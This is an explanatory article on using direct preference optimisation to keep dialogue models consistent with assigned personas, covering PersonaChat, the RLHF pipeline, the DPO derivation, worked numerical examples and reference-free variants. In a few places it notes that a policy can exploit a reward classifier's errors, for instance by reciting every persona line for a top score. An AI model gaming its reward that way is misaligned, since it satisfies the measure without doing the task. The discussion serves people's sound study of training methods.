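# Direct preference optimisation for persona-consistent dialogue

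## Personas, dialogue models and training from preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. It appeared in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure used to train early instruction-following chatbots. Researchers have since used DPO to keep dialogue models in character. A developer gives the model a persona, usually a few sentences describing the character it should speak as, but the model may still give a generic reply or one that contradicts the description. Persona consistency is the degree to which its replies reflect the persona and do not contradict it. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists emotional counselling, tutoring, companionship for older people and interactive storytelling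 among the uses that depend on it. Applying DPO to personas raises the questions of where the preference pairs come from and how much of the reward model, which DPO is supposed to eliminate, actually remains.

### A persona and three replies

Many of the experiments use PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between strangers playing assigned personas. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, had one set of crowdworkers write 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona and asked them to get to know each other, which produced 162,064 utterances in 10,907 dialogues. The persona writers saw only one example: a vegetarian who likes swimming, whose father used to work for Ford, whose favourite band is Maroon 5, and who started a job in advertising design last month.

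Suppose a model has that persona. After the two speakers exchange greetings, its partner asks what it had for dinner. Here are three replies it might give (invented for illustration).

| Reply | Relation to the persona |
|---|---|
| "Lentil curry. I gave up meat years ago." | Consistent: it reflects the line about being a vegetarian |
| "Nothing special, how about you?" | Generic: it would fit almost any persona |
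| "A big steak, I eat one every Friday." | Contradictory: a vegetarian would not say it |

A generic reply becomes a problem when a model gives it nearly every time. People often reply that way themselves, and a character who mentioned Maroon 5 in every answer would be tiresome. In an early trial, the PersonaChat workers talked about their own personas too much, and the researchers had to add an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them.

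PersonaChat also includes a harder, "revised" set of personas, in which a new group of workers rewrote each line without reusing its main words. For example, "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry". A model that only copies words from the persona does worse on these.

### Why next-token training can leave a model generic

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict example replies token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Write $p$ for the persona, $x$ for the dialogue history and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the human reply. The model being trained, or policy, is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ over replies, and SFT minimises

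$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid p, x, y_{<t}).$$

Every token has the same weight in that sum. In the curry reply, the persona matters at "lentil" and "meat", and perhaps at one or two other places. The other words can be predicted mostly from grammar and the words before them. For example, a model doesn't need the persona to predict "ago" after "I gave up meat years". So a model can greatly reduce the loss by learning to write fluent small talk while making little use of the persona.

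Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, measure how much of a response reflects its persona. They score each token by how much its log-probability drops when they delete the persona from the prompt. To check the score, they had GPT-4o write 100 short questions and answers from personas and mark the words that reflected the persona, and human annotators verified the marks. About a quarter of the tokens (200 of roughly 800) reflected the persona. The share is presumably smaller in ordinary conversation, since every answer in this set was supposed to follow from the persona.

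The same team then trained models with a loss that gives persona-dependent tokens more weight. On LongLaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing, the average gain over the uniform loss was more than 10%. This supports the dilution explanation, though LongLaMP consists of abstracts, product reviews and online posts rather than dialogue. The team also tested some of the models in multi-turn conversation. A small model trained on reviews with the weighted loss scored 2.78 out of 5 for fitting the user's preferences, against 1.27 with the uniform loss. Such a low score suggests that the uniform loss may have damaged the model's conversation generally, so the gap probably overstates the effect of dilution.

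The training data may also be part of the problem. Lee, Choi and Lee (2025), in *MoCoRP*, ran a classifier over ConvAI2, a dataset based on PersonaChat, comparing each human reply with each line of the speaker's persona. It classified 84% of the pairs as unrelated, 14% as supportive and 2% as contradictory. A high share of unrelated pairs is to be expected, because a persona there has four or five lines and a reply can hardly touch them all. The counts work out at about 0.6 supported lines per reply, so the humans did bring up their personas fairly often. The model has to learn which line is relevant at each point in the conversation, since most usually aren't.

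Early dialogue models sometimes failed to learn to use a persona at all. In the original PersonaChat experiments, adding the persona to the input of a standard recurrent network made its predictions slightly worse, raising perplexity (lower is better) from 38.1 to 40.5. A network with a separate mechanism for looking up persona lines reached 34.5. Current language models can attend to anything in the prompt, so they mostly avoid this failure, but Li and colleagues still attribute generic replies to next-token training.

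A model that minimised the SFT loss perfectly on unlimited data would use the persona exactly as often as the human speakers did, so the criticism applies to imperfect training on finite data. SFT also presents only good replies and therefore has no example marking the steak reply as worse than the curry reply. Comparisons between replies supply that information.

### The classical pipeline

The standard way to learn from comparisons goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which trained a reward model on human choices and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score under it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a three-step version of this method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

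1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Hired labellers write good answers, and the model learns to predict them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here. For a persona model, human dialogues such as PersonaChat can play this part.
2. **Reward modelling.** The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt and labellers rank them (33,000 prompts). A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single number that agrees with the rankings.
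3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, this time with no human labels. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. PPO restricts how far any one update can move the policy.

The reward model needs a rule that turns scores into choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. Take a preference pair, that is, two replies to the same persona and history, with $y_w$ the chosen reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. If $r$ is the reward, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

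$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid p, x) = \sigma\big(r(p,x,y_w) - r(p,x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores matters; adding 10 to both changes nothing.

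In the third step the policy does not chase reward alone. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(p,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved from that of a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and because the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers without it. For example, if the reward model has learned that mentioning the persona is good, a reply reciting all five persona lines might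 get the top score, although no labeller ever saw such a reply.

The pipeline worked well for general instructions. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, the pipeline is demanding to run. According to *Efficient RLHF* (2023), PPO requires at least four networks.

| Network | What it does | Updated during PPO? |
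|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | Writes the replies; this is the model people will eventually talk to | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the starting model's probabilities, for the drift penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores the replies | No |
| Value model (or critic) | Predicts the reward a reply will earn, as a baseline | Yes |

The value model predicts the reward to expect for a given prompt, and PPO compares each reply's actual reward with that prediction. If a reply receives 0.7 and the value model predicted 0.9, PPO makes the reply less likely; if it predicted 0.3, PPO makes the reply more likely. *HetRL* (2025) describes the order of one training step: the policy generates replies, the other three networks process them, and then the policy and the value model update their parameters. The process then repeats with new replies.

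The reward can come from a classifier instead of people. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, rewarded a dialogue model when a classifier found its replies consistent with the persona, and added a second module to judge whether the replies sounded natural. They evaluated the model with a different classifier, a sensible precaution because a policy trained against one classifier can learn to exploit that classifier's errors.

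### How researchers measure persona consistency

These classifiers perform natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, adapted the task to personas and built a training set of about 310,000 sentence pairs, mostly from PersonaChat. They define contradiction more loosely than logic does, so "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count as contradictory because one character is unlikely to say both. A classifier trained on image captions, the usual source of NLI data at the time, got 46% of the dialogue pairs right, while the same architecture trained on the new set got 86%.

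The C score is a common summary metric. The classifier compares a reply with each persona line, assigning 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction, and the C score is the sum of these values. The curry reply scores 1, the generic reply 0 and the steak reply −1.

This check compares a reply with one persona line at a time, so it misses contradictions that depend on two lines. If a persona has the lines "I am 20" and "my brother is five years younger than me", then "my brother just turned 18" conflicts with neither line alone. The score also increases when a reply repeats more of the persona, so a reply reciting five persona lines would earn 5. By the counts in *MoCoRP*, the human replies in ConvAI2 average only about 0.55, so scoring higher than that doesn't clearly make a model more humanlike. C scores from different papers are not comparable either, because they depend on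 the classifier. Li and colleagues report 84.1% accuracy for theirs and Lee and colleagues report 92.4%, on different tests. If one pair in fifty is a real contradiction, a classifier that is wrong one time in six could easily raise more false alarms than true ones.

An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare replies, can consider the whole persona and conversation at once. *Persona-Consistent Dialogue Generation via Pseudo Preference Tuning* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge which of two replies was better and compared its judgements with those of human evaluators on 109 pairs. Excluding draws, GPT-4o and the humans agreed 78% of the time. The humans declared a draw in 14% of cases and GPT-4o in 3%, so the judge tends to pick a winner where people see no difference. A single verdict of "better" also combines persona consistency with naturalness,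 even though a model can do better on one and worse on the other.

Other measures are usually checked against human ratings, but these are expensive and noisy. In the PersonaChat study, workers chatted with a model and then rated its consistency from 1 to 5. Giving the generative model a persona raised its average rating from 2.98 to 3.14, a difference within the noise given about 100 dialogues per model and standard deviations well above 1. The same workers then saw two personas and guessed which one the model had been playing. They were correct 72% of the time when the model had a persona and 51% when it did not. The ratings probably changed so little because the question concerned self-contradiction ("I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets"), and a model that never reveals anything about itself seldom contradicts itself.

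The measures that are easiest to compute, such as BLEU, ROUGE and F1, count the words a reply shares with a reference reply, usually what the human in the dataset said. Suppose the human answered the dinner question with "A big salad, I eat one every night." The steak reply shares six of its eight words with that answer, while the curry reply shares only "I". A contradiction can therefore score higher than a consistent reply that uses different words. Li and colleagues report such scores but caution that they may suit personalised dialogue poorly.

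### What DPO takes out

DPO keeps supervised fine-tuning, the preference pairs and the frozen reference model. It removes reinforcement learning, the separate reward model and the value model, leaving only the policy and the reference model of PPO's four networks. Rafailov and colleagues train the policy directly on the pairs, with a loss much like the one used to train a reward model. The policy no longer generates new replies during training and learns only from those already in the pairs.

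## The DPO loss for persona-conditioned replies

The DPO loss comes from the same objective that PPO maximises, expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues first find the best policy for a given reward. They then rearrange its formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model. From here on, $C$ is the dialogue history and $P$ the persona, as in Li and colleagues' notation, replacing the earlier $x$ and $p$. $\Pr$ stands for a probability.

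### The best policy for a given reward

For one persona and one history, the objective is a sum over all possible replies:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid C,P)\left[r(C,P,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)}\right].$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid C,P)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)\,\exp\!\big(r(C,P,y)/\beta\big)}.$$

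The denominator is almost a probability distribution over replies, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z(C,P)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)\exp(r(C,P,y)/\beta)$, fixes that and gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid C,P)=\frac{1}{Z(C,P)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)\,\exp\!\big(r(C,P,y)/\beta\big).$$

The objective equals $\beta\log Z(C,P)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

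Suppose the three dinner replies were the only ones possible, with invented rewards and $\beta=1$.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.674 |
| Generic | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.319 |
| Steak | 0.10 | −2 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The fourth column sums to $Z=2.19$, and dividing each entry by this total gives the last column. The generic reply still gets almost a third of the probability because the reference model gave it such a high probability. If the reference model gave a reply zero probability, that probability would stay at zero whatever the reward.

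### Why the normalising term cancels

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(C,P,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)}+\beta\log Z(C,P).$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible replies of ten tokens alone. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ depends on the persona and history, which both replies share. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

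$$\Pr(y_w\succ y_l\mid C,P)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid C,P)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid C,P)}\right).$$

The table shows this. The log-ratio, the log of the ratio of the optimal probability to the reference probability, is 1.22 for the curry reply and −2.78 for the steak reply. The difference is 4, which equals the difference between their rewards.

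The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts it until the labels in the data are as probable as possible. Writing $\delta$ for a log-ratio, the persona form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_{\text{chosen}}-\delta_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big],$$

$$\delta_{\text{chosen}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid C,P)},\qquad \delta_{\text{rejected}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid C,P)}.$$

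The margin is the difference between the two log-ratios. For each pair, a training program needs only four numbers, the log-probabilities of both replies under the policy and under the reference model.

Both replies must have the assigned persona in their prompt, however the rejected one was produced. Li and colleagues, for example, have their model write the rejected reply without seeing the persona, but they put the persona back when they compute that reply's log-ratio. If they left it out, one reward would contain $Z(C,P)$ and the other $Z(C)$, and the two would not cancel. Training would also make "Nothing special, how about you?" less likely when the model has no persona, where the reply is fine, instead of when it is playing the vegetarian.

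### The implicit reward

The loss has the same form as the one for training a reward model, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio where the reward model's score would be. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(C,P,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)}.$$

In DPO, the policy and the reference model together define a score for each reply, and training fits that score to the preference labels. Anyone who has both models can compute the score for a new reply. The claim that DPO has no learned reward model means only that it has no separate network for scoring replies.

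The score only makes sense for comparing replies to the same persona and history. Since only differences in reward matter, the data can't show whether a reply in one conversation deserves a higher score than a reply in another. Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a constant within each conversation, because such rewards also lead to the same optimal policy. They prove that exactly one reward in each family of equivalent rewards can be written as $\beta$ times a log-ratio, as long as the reference model gives every reply some probability. In principle, then, DPO can represent any preference that a reward model can represent under Bradley–Terry.

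A scoring model can also produce the preference labels. In one of the original DPO experiments, a sentiment classifier ranked four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, giving six pairs per opening. DPO needed the classifier only before training, whereas PPO uses it to score new text throughout. DPO obtained more reward than PPO for the same divergence from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. This is good evidence that DPO can optimise the objective it shares with PPO, but the conditions were favourable because the continuations all came from the reference model, unlike the human-written replies in persona pairs.

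It is less clear how well the implicit reward works on unfamiliar material. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rates DPO as weak outside its training distribution and reward-based training as strong, arguing that the DPO policy overfits to the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite in a small test. They trained models on summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and the reward-based method PPO, and then had them summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. The two findings may be compatible, because scoring unfamiliar replies is a different task from writing good ones, which a persona model has to do with characters it has never seen.

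### What a training step changes

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid C,P)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid C,P)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is short for $\hat r(C,P,y)$. (The paper's appendix prints the two rewards the other way round; the version in its main text, given here, is correct.) A training step goes against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$ sets how much the pair counts. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair has weight 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero. If the margin falls to −20, so that the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, the weight rises to 0.88. At a margin of +20 it is only 0.12, and training mostly moves on to other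 pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of chosen replies and lowering that of rejected ones without this weight. On summarisation, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row. The log-probability of a rejected reply has no lower limit, so reducing it further can always improve the unweighted objective, even after the model has stopped producing language. In DPO, this improvement shrinks as the margin grows.

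The subtraction also reduces the dilution problem in SFT when the two replies share an opening. Suppose the chosen reply is "I had a curry" and the rejected one is "I had a steak". The words "I had a" have the same probability in both, so their contributions cancel and the gradient comes entirely from the last word. The cancellation ends at the first word where the replies differ. A human reply and an independently generated one usually differ from the first or second word, and after that the loss doesn't separate differences that concern the persona from those that don't.

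### A worked example

This example uses $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original paper, and a pair to which the reference model gives log-probabilities of −20 (chosen) and −15 (rejected). The rejected reply is then $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the chosen one. This is a plausible starting point when a human wrote the chosen reply and the model wrote the rejected one.

| Stage | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
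|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −15 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After some training | −18 | −17 | 4 | 0.513 |
| Equally probable | −17.5 | −17.5 | 5 | 0.474 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\ln 2$. After some training, the chosen log-ratio is $-18-(-20)=2$ and the rejected one is $-17-(-15)=-2$. The margin is 4 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.4)\approx 0.513$. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the rejected reply is still $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable as the chosen one. The loss depends only on the margin, so log-probabilities of −22 for the chosen reply and −21 for the rejected one would also give 0.513, even though both replies would then be less probable than at the start, whereas here the chosen reply has become more probable.

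Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove the general rule in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected reply is higher than for the chosen reply by $c$, the chosen reply catches up only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, which is 0.474 here. They also checked how often this happens by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly by the time validation loss was lowest. Most of the progress came from widening the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

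The public models Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B show the same pattern. Both were trained with DPO, but each gave the chosen reply the higher probability on 42% of the pairs in one validation set. A model that perfectly optimised the DPO loss would typically have reached about 99%. Length explains some of the gap, since chosen replies tend to be longer and every extra token lowers a reply's probability. Correcting for length raised the figures to 54% for Zephyr and 53% for Tulu 2.

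Whether the middle row shows a failure depends on how strong the preference is. At the optimum, $\beta$ times the margin equals the log-odds that people prefer the chosen reply. If 60% of them do, the optimal margin is $\ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1\approx 4.05$, so a policy with a margin of 4 is almost optimal. The optimum makes the chosen reply more probable than the rejected one only if over 62% of people prefer it. If a fixed classifier picks the winners, the same pair always gets the same label, so the optimal margin is infinite and the margin can keep growing until training stops.

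Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use cases like this to make a stronger criticism in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO matches reward-based training only if the optimal policy gives the preferred reply the higher probability. Otherwise, they say, DPO improves the policy relative to the reference model but still leaves the rejected reply more probable. They describe the outcome correctly, but the DPO derivation never uses that condition, because $Z$ cancels whichever reply is more probable under $\pi^*$. They also acknowledge that the reward-based optimum can give the rejected reply the higher probability. The problem therefore seems to come largely from the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which both methods share.

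They also point out that the gradient weakens as the policy approaches a tie. This hardly matters in the example, where the weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.38. If the reference gap were 50 instead of 5, which could happen with long replies, the weight at a tie would be below 0.01 and the pair would be very hard to reverse. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that favours the preferred reply in absolute terms, and report better benchmark results with it.

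For dialogue, though, it isn't obvious that every chosen reply should be more probable than the rejected one. There are many ways to mention a curry and few ways to say "nothing special". If a hundred persona-specific replies are each a tenth as probable as the generic one, the model still gives a specific reply ten times as often. A log-probability of −17 is also about one chance in 24 million, so a user will almost never see either reply word for word, and the change matters only if it carries over to similar replies. Chen and colleagues likewise don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, it rose together with the share of outputs that a GPT-4 judge preferred while the policy was still near the reference model, but later it kept rising as that share fell.

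### When the assumptions fail

DPO and reward-based training have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover the relevant replies, and the policy can represent $\pi^*$. Each of these conditions can fail for persona data.

Bradley–Terry gives each reply a single score, which rules out circular preferences. A judge who attends to the persona in one comparison and to naturalness in the next could easily produce them. Many persona pairs, however, involve no judge at all: the chosen reply comes from one source, the rejected reply from another, and the label records which is which. Here the model happens to fit exactly. Given one reply from each source, the odds on which came from where depend only on how much more likely each reply is under one source than under the other. The reward is therefore the log of that ratio, and substituting it into the formula for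 the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid C,P)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid C,P)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid C,P)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y\mid C,P)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where the reference model already matches the distribution of chosen replies, as it roughly should after SFT on human replies. The paper derives which distribution of rejected replies leads DPO to a desired target policy. If the target would produce a reply less often than the reference model does, that reply should be more common among the rejected replies than in the reference model's output. On synthetic data built this way, DPO recovered the target more closely than four competing losses. The test confirms the algebra, but someone building a persona data set doesn't know the target's probabilities and so can't match this distribution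 exactly.

If the rejected replies come from the same model without the persona, the fraction measures how much more likely the persona makes a reply. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises this fraction to the tenth power, so a reply that the persona makes twice as likely gets a boost of $2^{10}=1024$ relative to one that the persona doesn't affect. A model that reached this optimum would probably talk about its persona constantly, much like the PersonaChat workers before their instructions changed. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the choice of when to stop is important.

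Coverage matters because the loss only measures replies in the pairs. Training on these replies also changes the probabilities of other replies, in ways the data don't control. If no pair contains a reply that recites all five persona lines, no term in the loss penalises such a reply. PPO would at least generate one and get a score for it, though not necessarily a low one. Xiao and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO came to favour replies unlike any in its data.

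Good coverage isn't enough if the policy cannot represent the optimum. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show this in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, using three replies and a policy with one adjustable number, $\theta$. If the dinner replies stand in for their abstract ones, the rewards are 3 for curry, 2 for generic and 1 for steak, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1 respectively. The policy starts at $\theta=0$, where all three replies are equally likely, and raising $\theta$ favours the generic reply at the expense of the curry reply.

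Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the generic reply with the steak reply. The labels correctly favour the generic one, and DPO can fit them only by raising $\theta$. The result below is for $\beta=1$.

| Reply | Reward | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3 | 0.333 | 0.090 |
| Generic | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 |
| Steak | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 |

The best reply has lost most of its probability, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.85. This happens even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. If most pairs compared the curry reply with the generic one instead, $\theta$ would move the other way and the policy would improve. Reward-based training with an accurate reward model would also improve it, because it optimises the average reward of the replies the policy writes.

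A language model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than this toy policy, but it still can't represent every distribution over $10^{47}$ replies. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then produces a compromise that depends on how often each kind of pair appears, so the balance between generic and contradictory rejected replies matters in persona data. Their alternative, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each training reply to account for what the policy can't represent. After training on general preference data, AuxDPO improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at ranking replies in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 32% over the base model, compared with 14% for DPO. That fits the theory, although the extra numbers could also help by compensating for mislabelled pairs.

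Reward models have limits too. For instance, InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods in all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
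|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reward-based training at least as good | Either may be better |

Collecting fresh pairs from the policy during training doesn't always close the gap in the lower left cell. With limited data, a separate reward model can do better than DPO even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model that exploits this has an error of order $k\log d/n$ after $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are roughly 35 and 1,000, ignoring constants. DPO can need more data because a simple reward need not remain simple when it is expressed as a log-ratio between two policies.

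Persona consistency looks like a reward of this simple kind, because checking a reply against a few persona lines is easier than writing a good reply. That would favour a separate reward model. But an NLI classifier that checks one persona line at a time can't represent the true reward either, so a persona model trained against it may well belong in the lower right cell, where the theory favours neither method.

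## What the reference model and β control

The DPO loss includes PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model only through the reference model and β. A developer has to choose both before training.

### Why the reference is usually the fine-tuned model

Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the replies in the pairs as the reference model. If that model is unavailable, as often happens with public preference data, they fine-tune a model on the chosen replies and use that instead. They did this with Pythia 2.8B before training it on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. For a persona model, human dialogues such as PersonaChat can supply the SFT data.

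SFT has to come first because DPO learns from the differences between two replies and is a poor way to teach what they have in common, such as writing one short turn and then stopping. A base model with no training on persona dialogue might answer the dinner question and then write its partner's next line. If both replies in every pair are single turns, the pairs do little to correct this.

Since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair begins with the same weight, 0.5. The reference then stays frozen. If a developer instead reset it to the current policy after every step, the log-ratios would return to zero each time and the weight would stay at 0.5 however far the policy had moved. Apart from a constant factor, this would be the unweighted method that produced the repeated "when". Less frequent updates can work, though. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating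 Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, cite TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, among the methods that reduce over-optimisation.

Freezing the reference model also saves memory. The log-probabilities it gives to the replies never change, so they can be calculated in advance and stored, as the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes for 01.AI's chatbot model. The reference model then doesn't have to be in GPU memory during training. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, this frees about 14 GB and leaves only one of PPO's four networks loaded. The report also describes reusing the computation for the context that the two replies share. In persona dialogue, this context is the persona and the history, which are often much longer than the reply.

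Stored reference values are valid only for a fixed set of pairs. Yi-Lightning's developers followed the first stage with two rounds in which the latest model generated 16 replies per prompt and a reward model selected the pair. They had to calculate new reference values for each round. They also needed a reward model, even though the DPO loss doesn't contain one.

### Training without a reference

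Removing the reference from the loss leaves

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid C,P)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid C,P)\big).$$

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) prove in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that this corresponds to maximising the expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. For replies of limited length, this is the same as using a reference model that gives every string of tokens equal probability. "Lentil curry" then has no advantage over a random string except its reward. Nearly all strings are gibberish, but the loss doesn't penalise gibberish directly because the preference pairs contain none. The policy starts out fluent, but nothing in the loss keeps it fluent.

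Liu and colleagues tested this loss on Mistral 7B, using 64,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 model and adjusts the score for length.

| Training | Best β | Score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 7.6 | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.3 | 359 |
| Same loss without a reference | 100 | 12.8 | 745 |

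The model didn't collapse. It kept about 60% of DPO's improvement, but its answers were twice as long.

The extra length may come from each pair's starting weight. If tokens have an average log-probability of −2, a 40-token reply has a log-probability of −80 and a 10-token reply has −20. Without a reference and with β = 0.1, a pair whose chosen reply is longer starts with a weight of 0.998, while a pair whose chosen reply is shorter starts at 0.002. The model would learn almost entirely from pairs in which the longer reply was chosen. With a reference, both pairs start at 0.5, because the reference also corrects for how probable each reply was to begin with.

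SimPO, a reference-free method from 2024, deals with this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens in a reply. As *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes, it also adds a target margin, $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid C,P)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid C,P)-\gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. SimPO needs no reference model, and it trains the policy on probabilities close to those it uses to generate text. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that DPO's implicit reward ranks a pair the same way as the policy itself only about 50% of the time. However, they say that removing the reference makes training markedly less robust. If training makes fluent text in general less probable, SimPO's loss doesn't penalise the change as long as the chosen reply keeps its margin over the rejected one.

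It is unclear whether DPO or reference-free methods give better models. Yuan and colleagues say that reference-free methods often outperform DPO, but Liu and colleagues found that some of this advantage came from a poor choice of β for DPO. ORPO, a reference-free method with an added SFT term, scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, above the 13.4 of Zephyr, a DPO model trained with β = 0.1, but below the 16.3 that DPO reached with β = 0.01.

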